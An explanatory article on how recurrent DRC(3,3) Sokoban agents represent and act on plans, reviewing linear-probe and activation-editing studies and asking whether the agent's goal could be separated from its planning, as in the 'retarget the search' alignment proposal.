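# Plan representations in recurrent Sokoban agents and whether the goal is separate from the planning

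## What is the Sokoban agent, and what would it mean for its goal to be separate from its planning?

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It is a common test of planning in artificial intelligence because one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a neural network to play it by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. They reported that their best design, DRC(3,3), solved 99% of the standard test levels, well ahead of networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. DRC(3,3) is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM with three layers that run three times for every move.

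Other researchers have since found sequences of future moves inside networks of this design, and have learned to read and edit them. DRC(3,3) is therefore useful for studying how a trained system's goal relates to its planning. The target squares might be an input to a general planner, which someone could give a different goal. Or the goal of pushing boxes onto targets might be part of the planning computation, so that no one could remove it separately.

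### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. The level ends when every box is on a target, and any box can go on any target.

Sokoban is hard because the player can push boxes but not pull them. To move a box away from a wall, the player would have to stand between the box and the wall, where there is no room. A box against a straight wall can therefore only slide along it, and a box in a corner can never move again. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, though the player can keep moving. Other traps are harder to spot. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels in which a box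 stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and another target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target looks like progress but blocks the corridor, so the player has to push that box out of the way first. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

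Nearly all the experiments use one public collection of levels, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *boxoban levels*, released under the name Boxoban. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, so play takes place on an 8×8 area. A program generates the levels at random, and they come in three grades:

- *Unfiltered* levels come straight from the generator: 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.
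- *Medium* levels, 450,000 for training and 50,000 for validation, are ones that a small trained DRC network failed to solve in ten attempts.
- *Hard* levels, 3,332 in all, are ones that a DRC(3,3) network failed in ten attempts after training on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels.

"Hard" therefore means hard for networks of this family, not necessarily for a person or a conventional solver. The grades also overlap somewhat in difficulty, because the unfiltered set still contains a few difficult levels.

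### The network

DRC(3,3) has an encoder, a recurrent core and an output stage. This account follows the version that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and described in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024).

The encoder takes a picture of the board in which each square is one coloured pixel: black for walls, brown for boxes, pink for targets, and green for the player. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the whole picture, turn it into 32 grids of numbers, each the same shape as the board.

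The core consists of three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory, is a standard recurrent network in which learned gates control how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. The convolutional version does this separately at every square of the board, using filters that cover the square and its immediate neighbours. Its hidden state, which it carries forward in time, therefore has the shape of the board. Each layer has a memory and an output, each with 32 channels, and each channel is a board-shaped grid of numbers. A researcher can look up the numbers at a given square and study how they relate to that square of the puzzle.

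One pass through all three layers is a tick, and the network makes three ticks per move. Write $i_t$ for the encoded board at move $t$, $s_t$ for the hidden state after that move, and $f$ for one pass through the layers. Then

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

Every layer receives the board directly at every tick, which adds up to nine times per move, so the network doesn't need to store where the targets are. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, so each move gets nine layers of computation in sequence. A filter that covers only adjacent squares moves information one square per pass, so nine passes can move it nine squares. A shortcut called "pool-and-inject" also gives each layer the average and maximum of its own previous output over the whole board.

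After the last tick, a dense layer of 256 units takes as input all 32 output channels of the top layer at every square of the board, and feeds two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the value output estimates the reward still to come.

The FAR.AI network has 1,285,125 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by present standards. Based on the published dimensions, the dense layer has about 819,000 of them, because it connects 3,200 inputs to 256 units. The three recurrent layers share about 446,000, and the encoder has about 18,000. Only the recurrent layers keep memory between moves, so whatever carries a plan from one move to the next must be in their weights.

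### Rewards and model-free training

In FAR.AI's version, the agent loses 0.1 points at every step. It gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. A thirty-move solution, the median length for the unfiltered training levels, scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points if the agent never pushes a box off a target. The trained network averages 10.52 on the unfiltered test levels. Training also discounts future reward by 3% per step, so a finishing bonus thirty moves away is worth about 4 points now. The agent therefore has quite a strong incentive to fill the nearest target right away, even in a corridor level, which requires patience.

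The network never receives these numbers as input. They are used only during training, which follows an actor-critic method. If a move leads to more reward than the value output predicted, training adjusts the parameters to make that move more likely in similar positions, and if it leads to less, training makes the move less likely. After training, the reward affects the network's behavior only through the parameters it helped set.

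DRC(3,3) is called "model-free" because its designers gave it neither a component that predicts how the world will respond to an action nor an algorithm that uses such predictions to compare courses of action. A model-based system has both. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, runs a tree search over a model of its game. DRC(3,3)'s ConvLSTM layers are general-purpose parts, but training may have produced something in the network that does a similar job. Guez and colleagues thought it had, judging only by behaviour, because the network generalised to new levels, learned from relatively little data, and solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move.

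### Two separately trained networks

The later findings come from two networks that have little in common beyond their design. Taufeeque's group at FAR.AI trained one, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined its weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Bush's group, based mainly at the University of Cambridge, trained the other.

| | FAR.AI network | Network of Bush and colleagues |
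|---|---|---|
| Board input | 10×10 colour image, outer walls included | 8×8×7 symbolic array, outer walls left out |
| Training | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| Reward per step | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Possible actions | four moves | four moves, or stay put |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The symbolic array marks each square as exactly one of seven things: wall, empty floor, box, player, bare target, box on a target, or player on a target. It has no separate marker for whether a square is a target, so the encoder has to learn that three of the seven categories include one.

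The step penalty matters when studying hesitation, because the FAR.AI agent's penalty for a wasted move is ten times as large as the other agent's. The other agent can also gain time by staying put, which the FAR.AI agent cannot do. A finding that holds in both networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run or one input format. However, the two projects are not wholly independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of both.

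### Plans and search

Guez and colleagues had said that the network plans without saying exactly what that meant. Taufeeque and colleagues split the claim in two.

A *plan* here is a sequence of future actions. Let $z_t$ be the network's current internal state, $s_k$ a possible later state of the puzzle, and $a_k$ the action the agent takes there. The network *causally represents* its plan if it meets two conditions. First, some simple model $m$, such as logistic regression, must predict the agent's future actions with reasonable accuracy, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$. Second, editing $z_t$ so that $m$ yields a different plan must change the agent's actions to match. The model has to be simple because a powerful one could work out a solution from the board by itself, and we would mistake that solution for the network's plan.

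A *search* process generates several complete or partial plans, predicts and evaluates the outcome of each, and selects the plan with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that DRC(3,3) causally represents a plan, but suspect, with low confidence, that it does not search. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, include evaluation in their definition of planning. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

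The difference matters for the question about goals because a plan in Taufeeque's sense is a list of moves, which doesn't include their purpose. A network could store and follow such a list without representing the goal of "boxes on targets". Search, however, needs some standard for ranking candidates. A replaceable goal would therefore be easiest to find in a network that searches, but the evidence that this one does is weak.

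### The case for a replaceable goal

The idea of swapping a trained system's goal comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers worry that training may leave a system with an internal goal different from the one its designers rewarded, which is called the inner alignment problem. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposes a remedy he calls "just retarget the search". He assumes that the system has an internal concept matching what people want it to aim at, and that training has given it a general-purpose search process. With good enough tools for reading the network, researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

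Wentworth lists several difficulties. Someone still has to choose the right target, and a slightly wrong one could be disastrous in a very capable system. The system may not already represent that target, in which case it would have to be built from the system's internal concepts. Either assumption could also be false.

The assumption about search is the one that bears on Sokoban. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. A route-finding algorithm such as A* is a simple case, because it accepts any start and any destination. Fast search needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, and Wentworth argues that these mostly depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line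 distance is a useful guide to road trips whatever the destination. Wentworth also argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one planner that can be reused on every subproblem is more compact than many specialised ones.

Sokoban has subproblems of this kind. Before each push, the player has to get to the square behind the box, and that square changes constantly. A mechanism that finds a walking route to any given square would be useful on every level.

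### The case against

Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that training would produce anything so general. One asked why training wouldn't fill a system that only ever has one goal with shortcuts specific to that goal. Another pointed to Stockfish, a chess program whose search could in principle be used for any goal, but which gets much of its strength from specialised knowledge of what wins games. That knowledge, including its tables of solved endgames, would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. The first commenter later accepted that training could plausibly find a reusable planner that calls itself on subproblems, but still expected trained systems to be closely fitted to the tasks they were trained on.

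The same worry applies to Sokoban. To find optimal solutions for their levels, Taufeeque and colleagues ran an A* solver whose heuristic was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. That solver still works if the targets move. But if the goal is to bring the player to a particular square, regardless of where the boxes end up, the heuristic guides the search toward the wrong states. Knowledge about corners can also depend on the goal. It is a fact about the environment that a box in a corner cannot move, but pushing a box into a corner without a target is a mistake only if the box has to end up on a target. A network could learn both separately, or it could learn a single aversion to pushing boxes into corners that have no target, and the two would look alike on the training levels.

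There are two hypotheses. The first is that DRC(3,3) contains a planner for moving things around a grid, with "boxes on targets" as a separate setting. The second is that the goal is spread through the weights that do the planning, affecting how strongly a target attracts a path, which pushes the network avoids, and when a path counts as complete. A mixture is also possible, and perhaps likely for a network of this size. Before we look inside the network, its training history favours the second hypothesis as far as the kind of goal is concerned. Wentworth's argument for generality relies on training with a wide variety of problems, but this network trained for two billion steps on Boxoban levels that varied in layout while the task was always to put boxes on targets.

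### Three tests of separation

"The goal is separate from the planning" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

(a) *The picture test.* Put the target squares somewhere else in the picture. Does the agent plan routes to the new places?

(b) In the *record test*, we leave the picture unchanged, edit the network's internal record of where a target is, and check whether the plan leads to the edited location.

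(c) *The new-goal test* replaces "boxes on targets" with a different kind of goal, leaves the planning machinery unchanged, and checks whether the agent plans competently for the new goal.

The training task requires the network to pass the picture test. Targets are in different places in each level and the network's parameters stay fixed during play, so it can only learn where the current targets are from the picture. A network that ignored the picture would earn very little reward. A network can still fail the test if it memorises its training levels. When Guez and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 levels, the small DRC(1,1) had a success rate 33.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels, while the gap for DRC(3,3) was 6.5 points. The two later networks solved 97% and 99% of new levels, which shows that they read the targets from the picture and don't rely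 on memorised solutions.

However, it cannot settle the new-goal test. Let $B$ be the layout of walls, boxes and player, and $T$ the set of target squares. If the goal is built in, the network computes some function $F(B, T)$, with the rule that boxes belong on targets fixed inside $F$. If the planner is general, it computes $P(B, G)$, where $G$ could be any of a wide range of goals and in ordinary play is "boxes on $T$". Training rewarded the network only for that form of $G$, so $P$ and $F$ can agree on every Boxoban level, including those the network has never seen, and no number of solved levels can distinguish them. The network's ability to handle different target squares is therefore no evidence that it could plan for a different kind of goal.

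The record test looks inside the network and is more informative. Success would show that the network stores the target's location somewhere an editor can find, and that planning uses that stored location, much as Wentworth's recipe requires. The edit would still only replace one target with another. Failure would be hard to interpret, because every layer receives the encoded board at every tick. That input would still show the target in its old place, and it might override an edit to the hidden state even if the record were cleanly separate from the planning.

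The new-goal test needs a goal that no arrangement of targets can express. Gathering the boxes in the top row doesn't qualify, because drawing four targets there expresses the same goal, which repeats the picture test. Walking to a chosen square without moving any boxes would qualify, and so would keeping boxes off the targets. Leaving the planning machinery unchanged matters as much. With enough further training, DRC(3,3) could presumably learn either task, but it might do so by building new planning machinery, and then its success wouldn't show whether the old machinery could serve another goal.

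## How much of the agent's future can be read from its hidden state?

To edit a plan inside DRC(3,3), a researcher first has to know where it is and what form it takes. The hidden state consists of unlabelled numbers, and in the network of Bush and colleagues, the memory of the three layers alone holds 6,144 of them. Both research groups applied linear probes to the hidden state and found that it encodes, square by square, much of what the agent will do for the rest of the level.

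### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. Let $g$ be the list of activations that the probe receives. For each possible answer, or class, $k$, the probe has a list of weights $w_k$ of the same length. It gives each class a score, called a logit,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

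by multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results. It then predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights.

In principle, the starting board is enough to predict everything the agent will do, because Sokoban has no randomness and the trained agent always takes its highest-scoring move. But a weighted sum of the hidden state's values cannot solve a puzzle, so if it correctly predicts a push twenty moves away, the network must already have done most of the computation needed for that prediction.

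Even a weighted sum can score well by exploiting simple regularities, though. The agent never steps onto a wall, so a probe that detects walls gets those squares right without any information about plans. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes of the same kind on the raw board. The gap between the hidden-state probes' scores and the baseline scores shows how much the network has added to what such a probe can read directly from the board.

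### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues expected a Sokoban planner to work with facts about individual squares, because what happens to a square depends on its neighbours. They gave each square two labels:

- *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction in which the agent moves the next time it steps onto the square.
- *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the agent pushes the next box to leave the square.

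Both labels have five classes: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the event does not happen again before the episode ends.

Take a room of nine floor squares with one box in the centre. The player starts at the middle of the left side, and the target is in the bottom right corner. The shortest solution has four moves. The player moves right, which pushes the box to the right-hand side, then walks up and right to get above the box, and finally moves down, which pushes it onto the target. At the start, the squares have these labels, with the approach direction before the push direction:

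| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | empty: never, never | empty: up, never | empty: right, never |
| Middle | player: never, never | box: right, right | empty: down, down |
| Bottom | empty: never, never | empty: never, never | target: never, never |

After the first move, both labels of the centre square change to "never", because both events are now in the past.

The labels depend on the agent's behaviour as well as the layout. The player could also solve this level in six moves by pushing the box down and then right, in which case the centre square's push label would be "down". A researcher can fill in the labels only after the episode ends, so the probe has to predict what this particular agent will do.

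The target square has the same two labels as an empty corner. Neither label indicates whether a square is a target, so a reader can infer the destination only from where the pushes stop.

### What the probes recovered

Bush and colleagues ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels to collect about 106,600 moves for training the probes. Another 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels gave 25,700 moves for testing. They trained separate probes on each layer's memory channels, recorded after the last tick of each move, and repeated the training from five random starting points. A 1×1 probe receives only the 32 activations at the square being predicted and applies the same 160 weights to every square. A 3×3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights.

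Accuracy would be misleading here because most squares are labelled "never". The published figures imply a share of roughly 80% for agent approaches and 90% for box pushes, so a probe that always predicted "never" would reach those accuracies. Bush and colleagues instead used macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes. The F1 score for a class is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases of that class that the probe identifies. A probe that always predicted "never" would have a macro F1 below 20%.

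Averaging the class scores in their appendix gives these results:

| Macro F1 (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, 1×1 probe | 80.2 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 22.6 |
| Agent approach, 3×3 probe | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 46.2 |
| Box push, 1×1 probe | 86.8 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 25.4 |
| Box push, 3×3 probe | 93.7 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 52.3 |

The 1×1 probe on the raw board scores only slightly better than always giving the same answer, and it never predicts up, down or left. The same kind of probe on the network's activations scores between 80% and 94%.

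The network stores each square's part of the plan mainly at that square, as a comparison of the two probe sizes shows. On the raw board, adding the eight neighbours raises the score by 24 points for agent approaches and 27 for box pushes, since nearby walls and boxes limit where things can go. On the activations, it adds only 1 to 8 points. If the network spread this information over the surrounding positions, a single-position probe would miss most of it. Some of the small gain on the activations may arise because paths are continuous, so a planned push into a square makes a push out of it more likely. Probes covering 5×5 and 7×7 squares showed the same pattern.

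This kind of probe also works on recurrent agents that run through their layers only once per move. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on Sokoban in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They set the probes' thresholds so that about 93% of the predicted agent moves were correct, then measured how many of the actual moves the probes found. A four-layer agent had the more complete plan at first, but a two-layer agent caught up within a few moves.

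### A map of arrows rather than a list of moves

An earlier paper, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024), found much less information about the agent's future in DRC(3,3). Chung and colleagues tried to predict the next five moves of several Sokoban agents, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five moves were right. They used a neural network with a three-layer Transformer, which is far more powerful than a linear probe, and trained it on up to 50,000 moves.

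For MuZero, the predictor was right 40% of the time when given only the current board and move, and 87% of the time when also given the most-visited line from MuZero's tree search. For DRC(3,3), adding the agent's hidden state improved accuracy only moderately. The improvement was also moderate when the predictor was given the activations of a plain convolutional network that Chung and colleagues class as non-planning.

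One explanation is that the hidden state contains a plan. Another is that it only describes the current board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second is hard to dismiss because the non-planning network showed a similar gain. But such a description would be unlikely to let a probe predict the direction of a future push with 160 weights, so the later probe results favour a plan.

The gain may have been small because this DRC(3,3) had trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as long as the one Bush's group studied. An appendix experiment by Bush and colleagues suggests another possible reason. They trained separate probes to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten moves ahead. Each probe received a layer's entire memory and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe, but the probes still beat the raw-board baseline by only a small margin.

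The network therefore seems to store something like a map with arrows that show direction but not timing. It does not seem to store an ordered list of moves such as "left, left, up, right", at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. To get the next five moves from the map, the predictor would have to follow the arrows from the agent's position, and where several planned paths meet, it may be unclear which one the agent will take first. This fits Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a plan, in which reading off an action also requires the later board position $s_k$, which shows which arrow applies.

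Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. The hidden state of DRC(3,3) did not improve the predictions. They suggest that the network may ignore the blue square because it has no effect on reward. However, their predictor also received the board, including the blue square, so a readable map of the agent's path in the hidden state should have helped even if the network ignored the square. The predictor may be partly at fault, because it compressed the board into 128 numbers before combining it with the hidden state.

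Bush and colleagues also tried other labels for the squares. In one version, they dropped the directions and labeled only whether the agent would step onto a square again, or push a box off it again. Scores rose only slightly, so the network records directions and not just a set of squares. In another version, they reversed the labels, using the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. With 1×1 probes, this lowered scores moderately for the agent and slightly for boxes. The original labels fit the rules of the game better, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it.

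In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them to find out whether it forms internal plans. Du and Chung had divided the findings of Bush's group into 11 parts. Their multi-agent system, Station, rediscovered 76% of them on average and did best on the probing experiments. Two rival systems rediscovered between 6% and 19%. The rival systems' research records suggest that they chose unsuitable probing targets early on, which hampered their later work. The agents had no internet access, but the original paper may have been in the language models' training data. The rival systems used the same models, so memory alone does not explain Station's success.

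### Predicting fifty moves ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues tested direction probes on hard levels, where an agent that greedily fills the nearest target will fail. For each square, the probes receive 192 numbers, which are the memory and output channels of all three layers. They left out the first five moves of each episode because the plan is still forming then. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions.

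These scores are not directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues. Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels, gave their probes more input, and pooled the classes before computing F1. They also describe their agent label as the direction in which the agent leaves a square, which Bush and colleagues found harder to read than the direction of approach. This may explain part of the lower agent score. Bush and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary unfiltered levels and used handmade ones for their editing experiments. Taufeeque and colleagues mistakenly write that these probes were evaluated on simple toy levels.

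The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Fifty steps is more than the median unfiltered training level takes to solve. The 90% figure covers only moves that happened, so predicting a push that never happens lowers the probe's F1 score but not this percentage.

In their later study of the network's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the same information without a probe. Of the 96 output channels in the three layers, 20 track the future moves of boxes and 10 track those of the agent. Some of these channels predict well up to about ten moves ahead, and others predict well from there to the end of the episode. With both kinds, the network can represent two plans for one square, such as one box soon crossing it to the right and another later crossing it downwards. The probes' labels record only the next crossing. Taufeeque and colleagues found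 similar channels in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points.

They regard the box moves, rather than the agent's own moves, as the plan. In the nine-square example, the two push labels are enough to reconstruct the solution. Pushing the box right requires the player to stand on its left, and pushing it down requires standing above it, so only the walk in between is missing. That walk is usually easy to find, and an open board may have several equally short routes. The agent's exact steps are therefore less essential to the solution and probably harder to predict.

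Networks without recurrence can have readable plans too. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box probe on a ResNet, a convolutional network that keeps no memory between moves. The probe reached an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels and predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The ResNet solved only 59% of medium validation levels, against 77% for DRC(3,3). A high probe score shows that a network's activations predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, but it is weak evidence that the network plans well.

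### Readable information may be unused

A probe score cannot show that the network uses the information. The network might compute where the boxes will go as a by-product and choose its moves using other activations that happen to agree with that prediction. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Both groups found cases where a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much editing the plan would change the agent's behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the agent's directions fairly well, but editing them seldom changed its next move on hard levels. Bush and colleagues also studied a nine-layer network that makes one tick per move. They could read box pushes somewhat better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but editing the plan worked much better at layer 6. They suspect that several layers carry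 the box plan but only layer 6 changes it.

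## Does changing the decoded plan change what the agent does?

If DRC(3,3) acts on the plan that the probes decode, rewriting that plan inside the network should change the agent's moves to match, whereas if the plan is only a by-product, the moves should stay the same. Both research groups tested this by editing the hidden state while the agent was playing. Edits to planned box moves often redirected the agent, even on hard levels. Edits to the agent's own planned steps worked almost every time on levels built for the test, but rarely on hard ones.

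### Two ways to edit a plan

Because a probe's score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations, the weights also show how to change the activations to raise the score. Bush and colleagues simply add them. To make the network represent a square as class $k$, such as "box pushed left", they take the 32 memory values $g$ that one layer holds at that square and replace them with

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

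This raises the score for class $k$ by $\|w_k\|^2$, the sum of the squared weights. The edit is the same size whether the network's current plan is close to the desired one or contradicts it.

Taufeeque and colleagues instead choose a level $\alpha$ that the score should reach and make the smallest change that gets it there. If $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the list of weights for the desired class, the new activations are

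$$h' = h + \hat{p}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p), \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}.$$

The term $\alpha - h \cdot p$ is how far the score falls short of $\alpha$. If the score is already at $\alpha$ or above, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the activations move in the direction of $p$, because any movement at right angles to $p$ would make the edit larger without affecting the score. Dividing by $\|p\|^2$ makes the step just long enough to raise the score to $\alpha$.

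Here is an example with two activations instead of the 192 that these probes receive. Let $p = (3, 4)$, $h = (2, 1)$ and $\alpha = 30$. The score is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$, which is 20 below $\alpha$. Since $\|p\|^2 = 25$, $\hat{p} = (0.12, 0.16)$, and the edit adds $20 \times (0.12, 0.16) = (2.4, 3.2)$. The new activations are $(4.4, 4.2)$, and their score is $13.2 + 16.8 = 30$. Adding $p$ instead would give $(5, 5)$ and a score of 35. If the activations started at $(6, 5)$, with a score of 38, the formula would leave them unchanged, while adding $p$ would raise the score to 63.

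Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other four classes to zero. In their search, the best values of $\alpha$ were 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions. The edit may not change the agent's behavior if $\alpha$ is too low, or may make the agent move at random if $\alpha$ is too high. The researchers report that they needed this more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

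### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues designed two types of level in which the agent can choose between a short route and a long one. Without edits, it takes the short one.

- In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can walk there by either route.
- In *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either route.

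At every step, they added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route. On the long route, they added a direction vector to one square. In Agent-Shortcut levels, this was the first square the agent would step onto, and in Box-Shortcut levels, it was the fourth box's starting square. They stopped adding the direction vector once the agent had stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it.

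They drew 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by reflection and rotation, which gave 200 levels per type. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes, which have random weights, scaled to about the same length as the real ones. They edited one layer at a time and averaged the results over five probes:

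| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box-Shortcut, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random baselines are surprisingly high. They also vary a lot. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the standard deviation across the five random probes is between 33 and 38 points, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. This is probably because almost any large vector, added along the whole short route, can disrupt the plan there and leave only the long route intact. Layer 3 gives the clearest evidence that the content of the box plan matters, since trained probes succeeded there in 80.6% of cases and random ones in 4.1%. The evidence from layer 1 is much weaker.

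The "never" vectors might act like a wall across the short route, in which case the experiment would show only that the agent avoids blocked squares. Bush and colleagues therefore also tried the direction vectors alone. Success fell in both types of level, but much more in Agent-Shortcut levels. They suspect that the network plans the agent's own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and relies on this less when it plans routes for boxes. Adding direction vectors to two or three squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong, probably because strong edits push the activations outside the range the network normally produces.

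In the examples shown, the plan decoded after four steps follows the long route, although the edit added a direction to only one of its squares. This suggests that the network filled in the rest of the route, and that the edit changed the plan as well as the next move.

### Edits that help the agent

The same kind of edit can also make the agent play better. Bush and colleagues made 200 versions of the corridor levels, in which pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks the way to another box. The agent solves none of them if it has to move immediately. They tried two edits, separately and together, and repeated them at every tick until the agent moved the nearest box.

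The first edit marks the target square at the mouth of the corridor as one the agent will cross on its way in. It does not directly edit the plan for the near box. The edit was highly successful when applied to layer 2. The agent pushed the box out of the way instead of onto the target, then solved the level. Editing the agent's planned path evidently changed its plan for the box as well.

The other edit marks the near box as one to push out of the way. It did no better than random vectors at layer 2, but worked much better than the edit to the walk at layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned paths at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 updates the box routes. This is a guess based on success rates, but it would explain why the two edits work best at different layers.

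### Changing single moves on hard levels

In handmade levels, the alternative route is always there and always leads to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know whether they could change any step of a plan, so they took positions from hard levels and edited the planned direction at the current square of the box or agent. They used two measures:

- The *average* causal effect treats each edit separately. It is the share of edits after which the box or agent goes in the direction that the edit specifies. They calculated it from about 24,000 cases.
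- The *best-case* causal effect tries all three alternatives to the planned direction and counts a success if at least one of them works without causing an obvious deadlock. This measure used about 8,000 cases, a third as many, as one would expect if three edits make up one case.

| Causal effect on hard levels (%) | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent directions | 7.1 | 20.7 |

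The results for boxes are good evidence that the network uses its box plan, and they meet the second condition in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan. In this test, the agent's own planned steps have only a mild effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because box edits seemed to fail when they would trap a box. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if it later had to move the box away from that wall to reach a target. Averaging over all three directions counts this refusal as a failed edit, even though the agent may be using the plan sensibly.

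However, the difference between the two box scores does not confirm this explanation, because the best of three attempts will nearly always beat the average attempt. If each edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% observed. The evidence for resistance to trapping moves therefore comes from which edits failed, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not report how many failures were of this kind.

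The effects of edits also tend not to last. In most cases, when the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network formed a better one and followed it. In one example, on a nearly empty level, they used box-direction edits to enforce a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed that route for those four steps, then switched to a simpler path on the fifth, when the edits were gone.

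An edit lasts longer when the agent has no reason to prefer a different path. In another small level, a box stands next to a target and the agent has two equally good paths. Without an edit, it walks three steps to the right, comes back and goes left. When, on the first step, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's planned directions along one path, it followed that path to the end.

There are at least two possible explanations for why the agent resists some edits and abandons others. The network may check the consequences of a planned push and correct the plan when they are bad. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the edits may instead have left the network in a contradictory state, causing it to malfunction. They changed only the current square of the box or agent, so the surrounding squares still held the old plan. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.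 In either case, the network receives the unchanged board at every tick, so it has the information it needs to rebuild a plan after the editing stops.

### Why agent edits worked on one test and failed on the other

Edits to the agent's path succeeded in up to 98.8% of Agent-Shortcut levels but changed only 7.1% of moves on hard levels. The two groups used different networks and editing methods, and their tests also differed. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent is walking freely when it reaches the fork, and the edits discourage the whole short route. On hard levels, the agent is often about to push a box, and the plan for that box already determines where the agent must go.

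Taufeeque and colleagues' tests on small levels support the same conclusion. Editing the agent's planned directions determined which of two equal paths it took. When many paths were possible, these edits had less influence, and editing the planned box directions guided the agent better. They conclude that the network prioritizes the box plan and uses the agent's planned directions as secondary guidance.

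### Editing channels instead of using probes

A probe's weights may also be a poor guide to what to edit. In Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the path-channel paper, the researchers worked without probes and edited individual channels directly. These included the path channels, in which, as Taufeeque and colleagues describe them, a high value at a square means that a box there will go in the channel's direction. They tested 10,000 moves and counted an edit as successful if it could make the agent take any alternative action, so the scores correspond to the earlier best-case measure:

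| Successful edits (%) | Probe | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Agent movement | 20.7 | 53.2 |

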